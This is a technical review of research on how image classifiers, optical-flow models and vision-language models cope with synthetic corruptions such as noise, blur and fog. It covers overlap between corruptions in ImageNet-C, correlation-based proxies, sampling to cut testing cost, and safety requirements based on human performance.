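Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for all 105 pairs of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. They used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and trained each network for 40 passes through the images. When they trained a network on a corruption, they corrupted half of the images in every batch.

Each corruption needs only one trained network per architecture, because that network can be tested on all the other corruptions. The study trained thirty networks, one per corruption for each of two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. This took two weeks on a single graphics processor, or about 11 hours per network.

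The corruptions that damage texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly, especially the three noises. The results were very similar for the two architectures, so Laugros and colleagues infer that the score does not depend on architecture, but two small convolutional networks are too few to establish that. The similarity does suggest that chance differences between training runs had little effect, which matters because the study apparently trained each network only once.

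### The frequency explanation

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as the shift from bright sky to dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, such as fur. Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image *X* from the corrupted image *C*(*X*) and measured how much of the difference was high-frequency:

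$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X\rVert^2}$$

where *H* is a filter that keeps only fine detail, and the double bars with the square give the total energy of the change.

Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise obscures their fine detail first. Many blurs also mainly affect fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies. If training on noise makes a network rely more on coarse structure, the training should improve performance on all corruptions that damage fine detail and worsen it under fog and low contrast.

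Yin and colleagues tested this by training one ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise and another on images put through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. They also applied the filter when testing the second network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and on 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

| Test images | Standard network | Trained on noise | With low-pass filter |
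|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 48.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 |
| Elastic transformation | 56.4 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
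| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on all three noise corruptions by about 25 points and lowered it on fog and low contrast by about 9 or 10 points. The low-pass filter also raised accuracy on noise, blur and pixelation and lowered it on fog and low contrast, which supports the explanation. JPEG compression fits the explanation less well, because the filter lowered accuracy on it by 9 points, more than on clean images, although noise training had raised it.

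Training networks on noise helped much more with glass blur than with the other blurs, even though glass blur belongs with the blurs for people. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaves more like a noise for networks trained with certain augmentations, probably because it shuffles pixels.

The harm under fog and low contrast may depend on how much noise the training includes. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added Gaussian noise to half of the training images, whereas Yin and colleagues added it to all of them. The ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained lost only about 2 points on fog and none on low contrast. They also started from a trained network, which may partly explain the smaller loss.

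Frequency does not explain every case of transfer. Yin and colleagues trained a network on small images with added "fog noise", which had the same average frequencies as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because photographs carry much of their information at low frequencies. Similar frequencies are a reason to check two corruptions for overlap, but they don't prove that one can replace the other.

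### How overlap biases an average

In Shen and colleagues' tests, leaving out a corruption would have saved at most an hour per model, while training one network for the overlap scores took 11 hours. Overlap also distorts a benchmark's average, which is a stronger reason to care about it than testing time. ImageNet-C includes three types of noise, so its average counts a model's robustness to noise three times.

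To look for this bias, Laugros and colleagues selected the eight corruptions with the highest average overlap: the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with AugMix and three other versions trained to be more robust. SIN+IN was trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs. DeepAugment was trained on images altered by distorting their representation inside another network. ANT was trained on noise that a second network generates to cause as many errors as possible. The table gives average corruption error, with the improvement over the standard network in brackets.

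| Model | Eight most overlapping corruptions | Other seven corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| SIN+IN | 71 (10) | 68 (5) |
| AugMix | 66 (15) | 65 (8) |
| ANT | 60 (21) | 68 (5) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (22) | 63 (10) |

All four models improved about two to four times as much on the overlapping corruptions as on the others. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which the developers of three of the models used to measure their progress. A simpler explanation for ANT is that it was both trained and tested on noise. In the detailed scores that Rusak and colleagues published, ANT improved by an average of 42 points on the three noises but only 8 on the other five corruptions in the group, so the noises account for most of its 21-point gain.

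These scores also show that corruptions can overlap without being redundant. ANT improved by 41, 42 and 44 points on the three noises, so the gain on any one of them would have predicted the gains on the other two. But it improved by only 3 to 11 points on the blurs, even though they also overlap with noise. A tester who had dropped the blurs would have greatly overestimated this model's robustness to them.

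The triple weight on noise can change which model ranks first. Over all 15 corruptions, ANT has a lower mean corruption error (63.3) than AugMix (65.3). If the three noises count as one corruption, with their average as its score, ANT's error rises to 66.9 and AugMix's falls to 65.0.

Neither ranking is right for every purpose. The weight given to noise should depend on how the system will be used rather than on how many noise functions the benchmark contains.

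### Corruptions that ImageNet-C misses

A benchmark can also leave out an important kind of corruption. Laugros and colleagues say that a benchmark covers a corruption if robustness to the benchmark implies robustness to that corruption. They looked for gaps by calculating the overlap between ImageNet-C's corruptions and a range of others, including rain and shearing.

Two corruptions did not overlap with any of the 15. "Border" paints a single-shade frame, 10 to 45 pixels thick, around the edge of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, this hides 17% to 64% of the image. "Obstruction" covers a random square 50 to 120 pixels wide, which hides 5% to 29%.

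| Model | Corruption error on border | Corruption error on obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four models did worse than the standard network on both, including DeepAugment, which had improved most on ImageNet-C. A general loss of accuracy can't explain ANT's result, because Rusak and colleagues report that ANT and the standard network were equally accurate on clean images. AugMix was slightly more accurate on clean images, which may account for its small gain on borders.

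Results on a benchmark designed to fill such gaps can still depend heavily on a few corruptions. On the ten dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose, two training methods, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, had slightly lower error rates than standard training. Two of the ten were a fine-grained noise and a checkerboard pattern. On the other eight, the methods' error rates were 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

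Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. This would prevent double counting but also exclude corruptions that overlap only partly. ANT's results on blur show how much information excluding them could lose. In their second 2021 paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, they instead use overlap scores to sort corruptions into six categories and draw equally from each.

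### Why noises did not overlap in the 2018 experiment

Strong overlap among noise types seems to contradict *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, in which networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise stayed near chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. But the two studies used very different training images, and Rusak and colleagues' training images were also very different.

| | 2018 experiment | Laugros and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
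|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Uniform or salt-and-pepper | Gaussian, shot or impulse | Gaussian |
| Training images without noise | About one in eight | Half | Half |
| Other changes to the noisy images | Greyscale, contrast cut to 30% | None | None |
| Maximum strength | Width of 0.9, or 95% of pixels replaced | As in ImageNet-C | Standard deviation of 0.38 or 0.5 |
| Transfer to other noises | Almost none | Strong | Strong |

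The 2018 test also used much harsher noise than ImageNet-C does. Its uniform noise, with a width of 0.35, has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20. Because the images had only 30% of their normal contrast, this is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, at full contrast. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38.

At ImageNet-C's severities, training on Gaussian noise also improves accuracy on other types of noise. When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise in this range, its accuracy rose from 29% to 67% on Gaussian noise, 27% to 65% on shot noise, and 24% to 64% on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise.

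Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise it took to make a network misclassify a typical image. Training on stronger Gaussian noise almost doubled the noise required, for both Gaussian noise (from 39.0 to 74.8) and uniform noise (from 39.1 to 74.9). The 2018 test may have been too harsh to show a gain of this size, and they point to its "vastly higher noise severities".

The shortage of clean training images is a less likely explanation. The two 2018 networks whose training left out only one noise still did poorly on that noise, even though their training included ordinary colour photographs.

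Neither of the later studies trained on salt-and-pepper noise and tested on uniform noise at mild severities, so the explanation is not certain. However, it fits the results of Shen and colleagues, whose models performed similarly under Gaussian and uniform noise until visual change exceeded 0.8. Testers can reasonably treat the noises in ImageNet-C as redundant for models at that benchmark's severities, but not at more extreme ones.

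### Newer networks

*Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) also trained networks on one corruption each and tested them on the others, and its results broadly support the pattern. Training on one corruption tended to help with similar ones but could reduce robustness to corruptions in other categories. Training on corruptions in the same category also changed the networks' weights in more similar ways.

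No study appears to have repeated the full set of overlap scores on vision transformers. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. In a small comparison by Mintun and colleagues, a vision transformer had an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on their dissimilar corruptions, which suggests that its robustness was not specific to ImageNet-C. Neither finding shows whether the same corruptions overlap for transformers.

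The overlap score may also work poorly for the strongest models, because it divides by the gain from training directly on a corruption, which can be small for these models. If training on blur raises a model's robustness to blur from 0.93 to 0.95, a gain of 0.01 from training on noise would count as half the benefit of training on blur, even if it were only chance variation between training runs. Repeating each training run several times would reduce this problem but take a lot of computation for large models.

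## Correlations across models and how few corruptions are enough

Measuring overlap requires training a new network on every corruption, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Correlations take less because they use models that already exist. A tester measures many models' robustness to two corruptions and checks whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. A correlation of 1 means one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. A negative correlation means models that are more robust to one corruption tend to be less robust to the other.

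### Six categories of corruption

In their second 2021 study, Laugros and colleagues used overlap scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories. They then checked the categories on 21 models and found a mean correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different ones. Corruptions that overlap in training therefore also tend to rank models similarly.

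Models' scores on corruptions in the same category are correlated, but not perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.67 corresponds to about 45%. A tester who keeps only one corruption from a category may miss more than half of the variation between models on another.

With 21 models, the correlation for any single pair of corruptions is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 is about 0.34 to 0.85, and for 0.10 it is about −0.35 to 0.51. Averaging over many pairs helps, but every pair uses the same 21 models, so a different set of models could shift all the correlations together.

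### Small benchmarks as predictors of natural robustness

The team also tested which mixtures of corruptions best predict robustness to natural changes, meaning differences between photographs that were not produced by corruption software. They built thousands of small benchmarks from the 40 corruptions and correlated the models' scores on each with their robustness to natural changes.

Benchmarks of six corruptions from two categories had a mean correlation of 0.668 with natural robustness. Six corruptions from six categories raised this to 0.716, and eighteen from six categories raised it to 0.748. Spreading the same number of corruptions over more categories therefore helped more than tripling their number, so it is better to cover every category before adding a second corruption from any of them. The team also recommends balancing the categories to avoid problems such as ImageNet-C's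 triple weight on noise.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose there are six equally large categories with many corruptions each, and every pair has a correlation of 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories. If all scores are on the same scale, the correlation between a small benchmark's average and the average over all corruptions is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{\rho}_{\text{all}}}{\bar{\rho}_{\text{small}}}}$$

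where each *ρ̄* is the average correlation over all pairs in a set, including each corruption paired with itself. In the full set, a sixth of the pairs have a correlation of 0.67 and the rest 0.10, so the average is 0.195. In a benchmark with one corruption from each category, six of the 36 pairings are of a corruption with itself and the other 30 have a correlation of 0.10. The average is 0.25, which gives *r* = √(0.195/0.25), or 0.88.

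| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories | Calculated correlation with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.96 |

Adding five corruptions from the same category to a single corruption raises the correlation only slightly, while adding five from other categories doubles it. The differences in predicting robustness to natural changes were much smaller, presumably because natural changes are not simply a mixture of synthetic corruptions.

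*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a larger comparison from 2020, gives less support to that prediction. It tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. Training on large datasets was the main method that did improve natural robustness.

Both results could be right. If more training data improves robustness to both synthetic corruptions and natural changes, the two kinds of robustness will be correlated across models, even if a particular training method improves only the first. A correlation of 0.716 also leaves about half the variation unexplained. A good score on a small, balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of natural robustness for a model trained on similar corruptions.

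### Proxies chosen by rank correlation

A tester can also ignore the categories and look directly for corruptions that give results similar to those from all the others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction*, for systems that use video to track a camera's movement and build a 3D model of its surroundings. Their benchmark has 124 settings, and they ran each experiment three times in eight scenes, so testing fewer corruptions would save many runs.

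They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the systems instead of their scores:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's ranks under the two corruptions. Among 16 image corruptions, Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and spatter (drops on the lens) had high correlations with the others. Xu and colleagues suggest these four as proxies that give a rough estimate of performance on degraded images, while accepting that they may miss specific effects.

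The evidence is thin because it comes from only five neural systems, one of them in two versions. If each correlation compares only these six, 6 of the 720 possible rankings would give two unrelated corruptions a correlation of 0.94 or more. Sixteen corruptions form 120 pairs, so about one pair would correlate this highly by chance. The systems also differed greatly on clean video, where one misjudged the camera's path by an average of 12.1 centimetres and the others by 0.4 to 1.5. A system that far behind will probably rank near the bottom under most corruptions, which raises the correlations between them.

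The proxies also apply only to corrupted images. An older system that matches distinctive points between frames often lost track of the camera under image corruptions, but handled fast motion better than most of the neural systems. Tests using only noise and spatter would not have shown this strength.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) provides enough detail to check whether noise is a good proxy elsewhere. The benchmark applies 20 corruptions to video and measures how much each changes a model's output compared with the clean version. Nine of the models estimate optical flow, which is how each point in the picture moves between frames. Ranking these nine by their average output change under each corruption gives the following correlations with their ranking under Gaussian noise.

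| Corruption | Rank correlation with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| Shot noise | 1.00 |
| Speckle noise | 0.93 |
| Impulse noise | 0.88 |
| Frost | 0.62 |
| Defocus blur | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.00 |
| Rain | −0.18 |
| Fog | −0.30 |
| Snow | −0.67 |

The nine models rank in exactly the same order under Gaussian and shot noise, so either could replace the other for ranking. But Gaussian noise is a poor proxy for the rest of the benchmark, since its rank correlation with the average over all 20 corruptions is −0.13. FlowNet2 was the most stable model under Gaussian noise and the least stable under snow.

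With only nine models, unrelated rankings would give correlations between −0.7 and 0.7 about 95% of the time, so only the three noise results are clearly different from zero. Even so, the results show that a proxy that works for one task and set of models may fail for another. To choose proxies reliably, a tester has to run all the corruptions on a varied group of models first, so proxies save time only on later models.

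### Failures that a good proxy can miss

A proxy can rank models well overall and still miss a serious failure. Suppose ten models rank in the same order under two corruptions, except that the best model under the first is fifth under the second. The rank correlation is still 0.88, but a developer who used the first corruption to pick a model for the second would choose poorly.

The optical-flow models showed a similar pattern. Oei and colleagues ranked them across the 20 corruptions by average, median and a voting method that compares models in pairs, and SEA-RAFT came first each time. But it had the largest average change of all nine models under JPEG compression, so it might be a bad choice for heavily compressed video.

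Performance on synthetic corruptions can also correlate with real-world performance overall but predict it poorly for individual conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' performance on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 with their performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

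| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models in general, though not for every condition. This is fair on average, but a synthetic corruption may not be the best predictor of performance on the real condition it is named after. Synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in performance on real fog, while synthetic frost accounts for 46%. Synthetic snow, however, predicted performance well even though it looks different from real snow to a person.

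Dropping corruptions is riskiest when serious failures are rare. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy on MMBench in only about five of 133 settings. Someone who tested six random settings would miss all five 79% of the time and might conclude that the model had no serious weakness. Choosing settings from different categories should improve the odds only if the categories separate harmful settings from harmless ones.

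Redundant pairs may also be scarce in a benchmark designed to be varied. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 corruptions. Of the 253 corruption pairs, one had a correlation above 0.90 and seven had correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. The benchmark has two noises and two blurs, compared with three noises and four blurs in ImageNet-C, which probably explains part of the difference.

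Hasan and Peng kept all 23 corruptions because models can score similarly on two corruptions but fail for different reasons. Those reasons matter more to a developer than to someone who only wants a ranking. Haze and overexposure can both make heads hard to separate from the background, but a developer might fix overexposure by changing the camera's settings, which wouldn't help with haze.

### Testing fewer images instead

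Testers can often save more by keeping every corruption and using less data for each. In Oei and colleagues' benchmark, running one model on all 20 corruptions produces 2.1 terabytes of results, too much for researchers to upload to a public ranking. The benchmark therefore scores only 0.05% of the data, which takes up 1.2 gigabytes.

The scores hardly changed. Eight of the nine optical-flow models had the same average to two decimal places, and the ninth moved from 4.30 to 4.29. An older scheme kept 20 times as much data (1% of the total) but was less accurate, giving SEA-RAFT a score of 3.19 instead of 2.96, because it included a few frames at full resolution that had far too much influence on the average. The newer method reduces storage and uploading more than computing, since a model still has to process whole frames before its output can be sampled.

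For classification, using fewer images also reduces computation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used 100,000 random images at each severity from an ImageNet-C set with 19 corruptions, instead of all 950,000, which leaves about 5,300 per corruption. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for one corruption and 0.16 for the average over all 19.

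Using 1,000 random images for each of ImageNet-C's 75 settings would make the test 50 times smaller, with a standard error of at most 1.6 points per setting. Keeping six of the 15 corruptions and all their images would make it only 2.5 times smaller. The error from sampling images is also easy to estimate in advance, but the error from leaving out a corruption depends on how models would have done on it.

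Sampling works less well when the original test is small. *VLM-RobustBench* uses a fifth of the questions from each of its two sources, balanced across subjects, which leaves 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. At 88% accuracy, 869 questions give a standard error of 1.1 points. Using the same questions for clean and corrupted images makes the estimated drop in accuracy more precise, but drops of a point or less are still hard to distinguish from chance.

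Using fewer severities could also reduce testing, though the drawback is clearer. Oei and colleagues use only one severity per corruption, chosen so that most corruptions would reduce an image-similarity score to about the same level. This keeps the benchmark manageable, but it can't show whether two models swap ranks as a corruption gets stronger, as some did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### Why correlations depend on the models tested

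The correlation between accuracy on two corruptions depends on which models are tested. In a group that runs from AlexNet to the best recent networks, all with ordinary training, the better networks will probably do better under both noise and fog, so the two will have a high correlation. Yin and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to training greatly improved accuracy on noise and reduced it on fog. The correlation would therefore probably be negative in a group of copies of one network that differ only in how much Gaussian noise their training included.

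Differences in general accuracy between models can make almost any two corruptions look redundant. Subtracting the accuracy predicted from a model's clean score helps to isolate robustness, but it doesn't remove the effect of training. Mintun and colleagues showed that augmentation methods can improve scores on ImageNet-C much more than scores on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. The two sets of corruptions would therefore look less related in a group with many models trained this way than in a group trained in other ways.

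This is a particular problem for vision-language models, which differ in their image network, language model and training data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Correlations between blur and other corruptions could therefore change with the mix of designs in the sample. *VLM-RobustBench* also found different weaknesses in different model families, and its main comparison includes nine models from only four families. Models from the same family are likely to have similar weaknesses, so these nine provide less evidence than nine independent models would.

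No study appears to have published a full set of correlations between corruptions for vision-language models, so researchers who reduce their tests must rely on results from other kinds of model. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus questions about degraded pictures and had them state their confidence. They tested defocus blur, JPEG compression and only one type of noise, Gaussian, on the grounds that different noises have very similar effects. Using fewer corruptions was worthwhile because they had to check more than 3,700 answers by hand. Their assumption about noise is plausible given the results for classifiers and optical flow, but they did not test it.

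Their results also suggest that whether corruptions are redundant can depend on how hard the test questions are. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On easy questions, this error grew noticeably with the severity of Gaussian noise but hardly at all with the severity of blur or JPEG compression. On hard questions, it grew with all three, so a tester who used only those questions might have concluded that one corruption was enough.

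## Using human performance as a requirement in safety testing

An engineer who fits a vision system to a car has to decide how much frost or darkness it must handle. Ranking models doesn't set this requirement, since even the best one may not be good enough. Hu and colleagues proposed basing the requirement on human performance, meaning that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions about it, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

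The use of human performance as a requirement began with *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues. It used an image-quality measure, rather than human participants, to estimate how much noise people would fail to notice. For one street photograph, the estimated limit was a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original image, which counts as a failure too because the noise changed the answer.

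The limit is doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26. That is about two-thirds the standard deviation of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and most people would notice it easily. The 2022 study used people's answers instead.

### The two requirements

Both requirements apply only up to a threshold of visual change. Correctness preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on corrupted images as on the originals. Prediction preservation requires it to keep its answers as often as it does when the image has hardly changed:

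$$m_{t_c} \ge m_0 \qquad\qquad s_{t_p} \ge s_0$$

where *m*₀ is accuracy on the originals and *m*<sub>t_c</sub> is accuracy on corrupted images with a visual change of at most *t*<sub>c</sub>. Similarly, *s*<sub>t_p</sub> is the share of answers that stay the same up to a visual change of *t*<sub>p</sub>, and *s*₀ is that share for the least changed images.

A model could meet either requirement and still behave badly. It could keep the same accuracy while missing ten cars it used to recognise and finding ten it used to miss, or it could keep all its answers, including the wrong ones.

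A model can meet either requirement without human-level accuracy. A model that is 70% correct on both clean and frosted images would meet the first requirement, even though a model that drops from 99% to 98% would fail it. Engineers therefore also have to set a minimum accuracy on clean images.

### Finding the point at which people are affected

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of eight corruptions, they paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with corrupted copies. Five people judged each image as "car" or "not car", with the usual 200-millisecond exposure and noise mask, which gave 80,000 answers, half of them on the originals.

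Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs into intervals of visual change, smoothed the results and ran a one-sided binomial test on each interval. The test gives the probability of a score this low if people were really as accurate as on the originals. The threshold is the first interval in which the drop is statistically significant. (The paper prints the condition as a probability of at least 0.05, but a significant drop requires one below 0.05.)

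Suppose people are 95% correct on the originals and an interval contains 100 answers. A score of 90 or lower would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so it would count as a drop. A score of 91 or lower would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a score of 91 would not count as a drop.

| Corruption | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
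|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour-channel (RGB) shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The last two columns come from a second experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. People tolerated much less frost and compression on these, so a threshold from one image collection doesn't apply to another. Hu and colleagues accept this, and expect human data to be reusable only for the same task and similar images, such as road scenes from one region taken with similar cameras. They found that random subsets of their own data gave human curves similar to those from the full set, but this is weak evidence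 of reusability because each subset contained 60% of the full set's images.

The thresholds also depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 answers in an interval instead of 100, a fall from 95% to about 94% would be significant. A larger experiment would therefore tend to produce lower thresholds, which are easier for a model to meet.

Testing many intervals can also lower a threshold, because each test adds a chance of detecting a drop that isn't real. That could explain why the prediction threshold for contrast is only 0.28, even though accuracy held until 0.77.

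### Checking models against the thresholds

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on car recognition, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. They found this unsurprising, because the models' training data did not cover the range of changes that people tolerate. The pass rule may be a more important reason. A model passes only if

$$\Delta m + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0$$

where Δ*m* is its loss of accuracy and *σ* is the uncertainty in that loss. People count as unaffected until the data show a drop, whereas a model counts as affected until the data rule one out. A model that lost no accuracy at all would pass only about one time in 20.

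ResNet-50 was 99.53% correct on the original images and lost 0.45 points under Gaussian noise, with an uncertainty of 0.61 points. At that uncertainty, it would have to gain 1.0 point to pass, which would put its accuracy on noisy images above 100%. Testing more images would reduce the uncertainty, but a model completely unaffected by noise would still usually fail. Allowing a small loss, as an equivalence test does, would solve the problem. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), a paper on safety cases, uses the softer standard that performance stay "reasonably unaffected". This leaves room for a small loss, though an engineer would have to choose how much to allow.

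The checks were more informative for comparing models. ImageNet-C doesn't cover the full range of Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost that people tolerate. CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent benchmark of small images, has the same gap for JPEG compression. A model can rank well on that corruption because the test leaves out the heavier compression that people can handle. The table shows four of the seven models tested on JPEG compression, with losses in percentage points and ranks in brackets.

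| Model | Rank on CIFAR-10-C | Loss of accuracy | Loss of prediction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT (adversarial training) | 1 | 4.84 (5) | 2.17 (1) |
| RLAT combined with AugMix | 2 | 2.83 (2) | 6.25 (7) |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 3 | 2.14 (1) | 2.55 (2) |
| Standard | 7 | 5.93 (7) | 5.95 (6) |

The benchmark's top model lost more than twice as much accuracy as the third-ranked one. The second-ranked model kept most of its accuracy but changed its answers more than any other model, a weakness that an accuracy test can't detect.

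The evidence from ImageNet is much weaker. The model that ranked first for accuracy under Gaussian noise came fifth of six for prediction consistency, which Hu and colleagues count as a newly discovered weakness. But its consistency fell by only 0.1 points, less than the 0.45-point uncertainty for ResNet-50 on the same measure. All the ImageNet models were over 99% correct, but if the test images came evenly from all 1,000 categories, a model that never answered "car" would also be right almost every time, because few of those categories are cars.

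### Choosing which corruptions to test

Hu and colleagues consider a corruption safety-related if it can lead to a hazard in real use. They judged this with *CV-HAZOP*, a public checklist of more than 900 hazards for computer vision. The checklist applies a safety engineering procedure in which analysts go through a process part by part and consider how each property could go wrong. For vision, the parts include the light source, the medium between camera and object, the object and the camera. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry for a camera with too little focus.

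The checklist excluded only five of 50 different functions in ImageNet-C and the Albumentations library, since the other 45 matched an entry. Two practical rules then reduced the 45 to eight. The first kept the 31 functions that could produce a continuous range of strengths, and the second kept one function per entry.

Keeping one corruption function per entry in the group's *Transformations Collection* treats the other functions under that entry as redundant. The collection puts frost, snow, fog and glass blur under a single entry, the texture of the medium. The study used frost to represent all four, which is probably why it has no human data on snow or fog. Later human data from Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt that these functions are redundant, because human performance curves differed between frost and glass blur. They also differed between defocus blur and motion blur, which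 share another entry.

In *What to Check*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) turned to selecting corruptions systematically. On a poster, Hu and colleagues describe an automatic method that first extracts the change to the scene from a description of a hazard, such as "frost" from "frost on the windshield". It then looks for a function with a matching description, such as one that adds artificial frost. This saves engineers from comparing long lists by hand, but because the method matches descriptions, someone still has to check that the function's output looks like frost.

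### Splitting a task to reuse human data

A car's vision system has to find objects as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirements to such tasks by splitting them into parts. Object detection becomes locating an object and then classifying it, and the precision of the whole is the product of the two:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{precision}_{\text{location}} \times \text{precision}_{\text{class given location}}$$

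If 90% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and it names 80% of those objects correctly, its overall precision is 72%. A detector that meets the requirement for both parts therefore meets it for the whole task. But a detector can meet the requirement for the whole task and still fail it for one part, because better naming can make up for worse locating.

Scoring each requirement separately can reveal differences that a combined score hides. Two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, when finding people in photographs. The first scored 0.77 out of 1 for meeting the location requirement and 0.84 for classification, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer would need to improve location in the first detector and classification in the second.

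Splitting the task also saves human effort. Instance segmentation involves locating and naming objects, as detection does, and then outlining each one. A tester who already has human data for detection only needs people to draw the outlines. Hu and colleagues estimate that this could cut experiment time by 33%. That figure would follow if outlining the objects takes as long as locating and naming them combined, and it applies only to a tester who needs data for both tasks.

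The reuse depends on people performing each part as they would within the whole task. Suppose people can find 80% of objects in frost. They can name 95% of the objects they find, but only 60% of the ones they miss, once those are marked for them. In the full task they would find and name 76% of all objects. If the classification experiment marks every object, they name 88%, and multiplying that by the 80% they can find gives about 70%. This underestimates their performance because the experiment included objects they would not have found.

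### When people are the wrong standard

A requirement based on human performance is too lenient for corrupted images that models recognise better than people do, such as those with LAION-C's luminance checkerboard. A human threshold there would exclude many images that a good model can recognise, so a much worse model could fail on all of those images and still meet the requirement. Colour jitter could raise the same problem, since its threshold of 0.48 leaves about half the scale untested.

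The brief exposure may also make the thresholds too low for a safety engineer, who wants to know what an attentive driver would see in a moving scene with more time to look.

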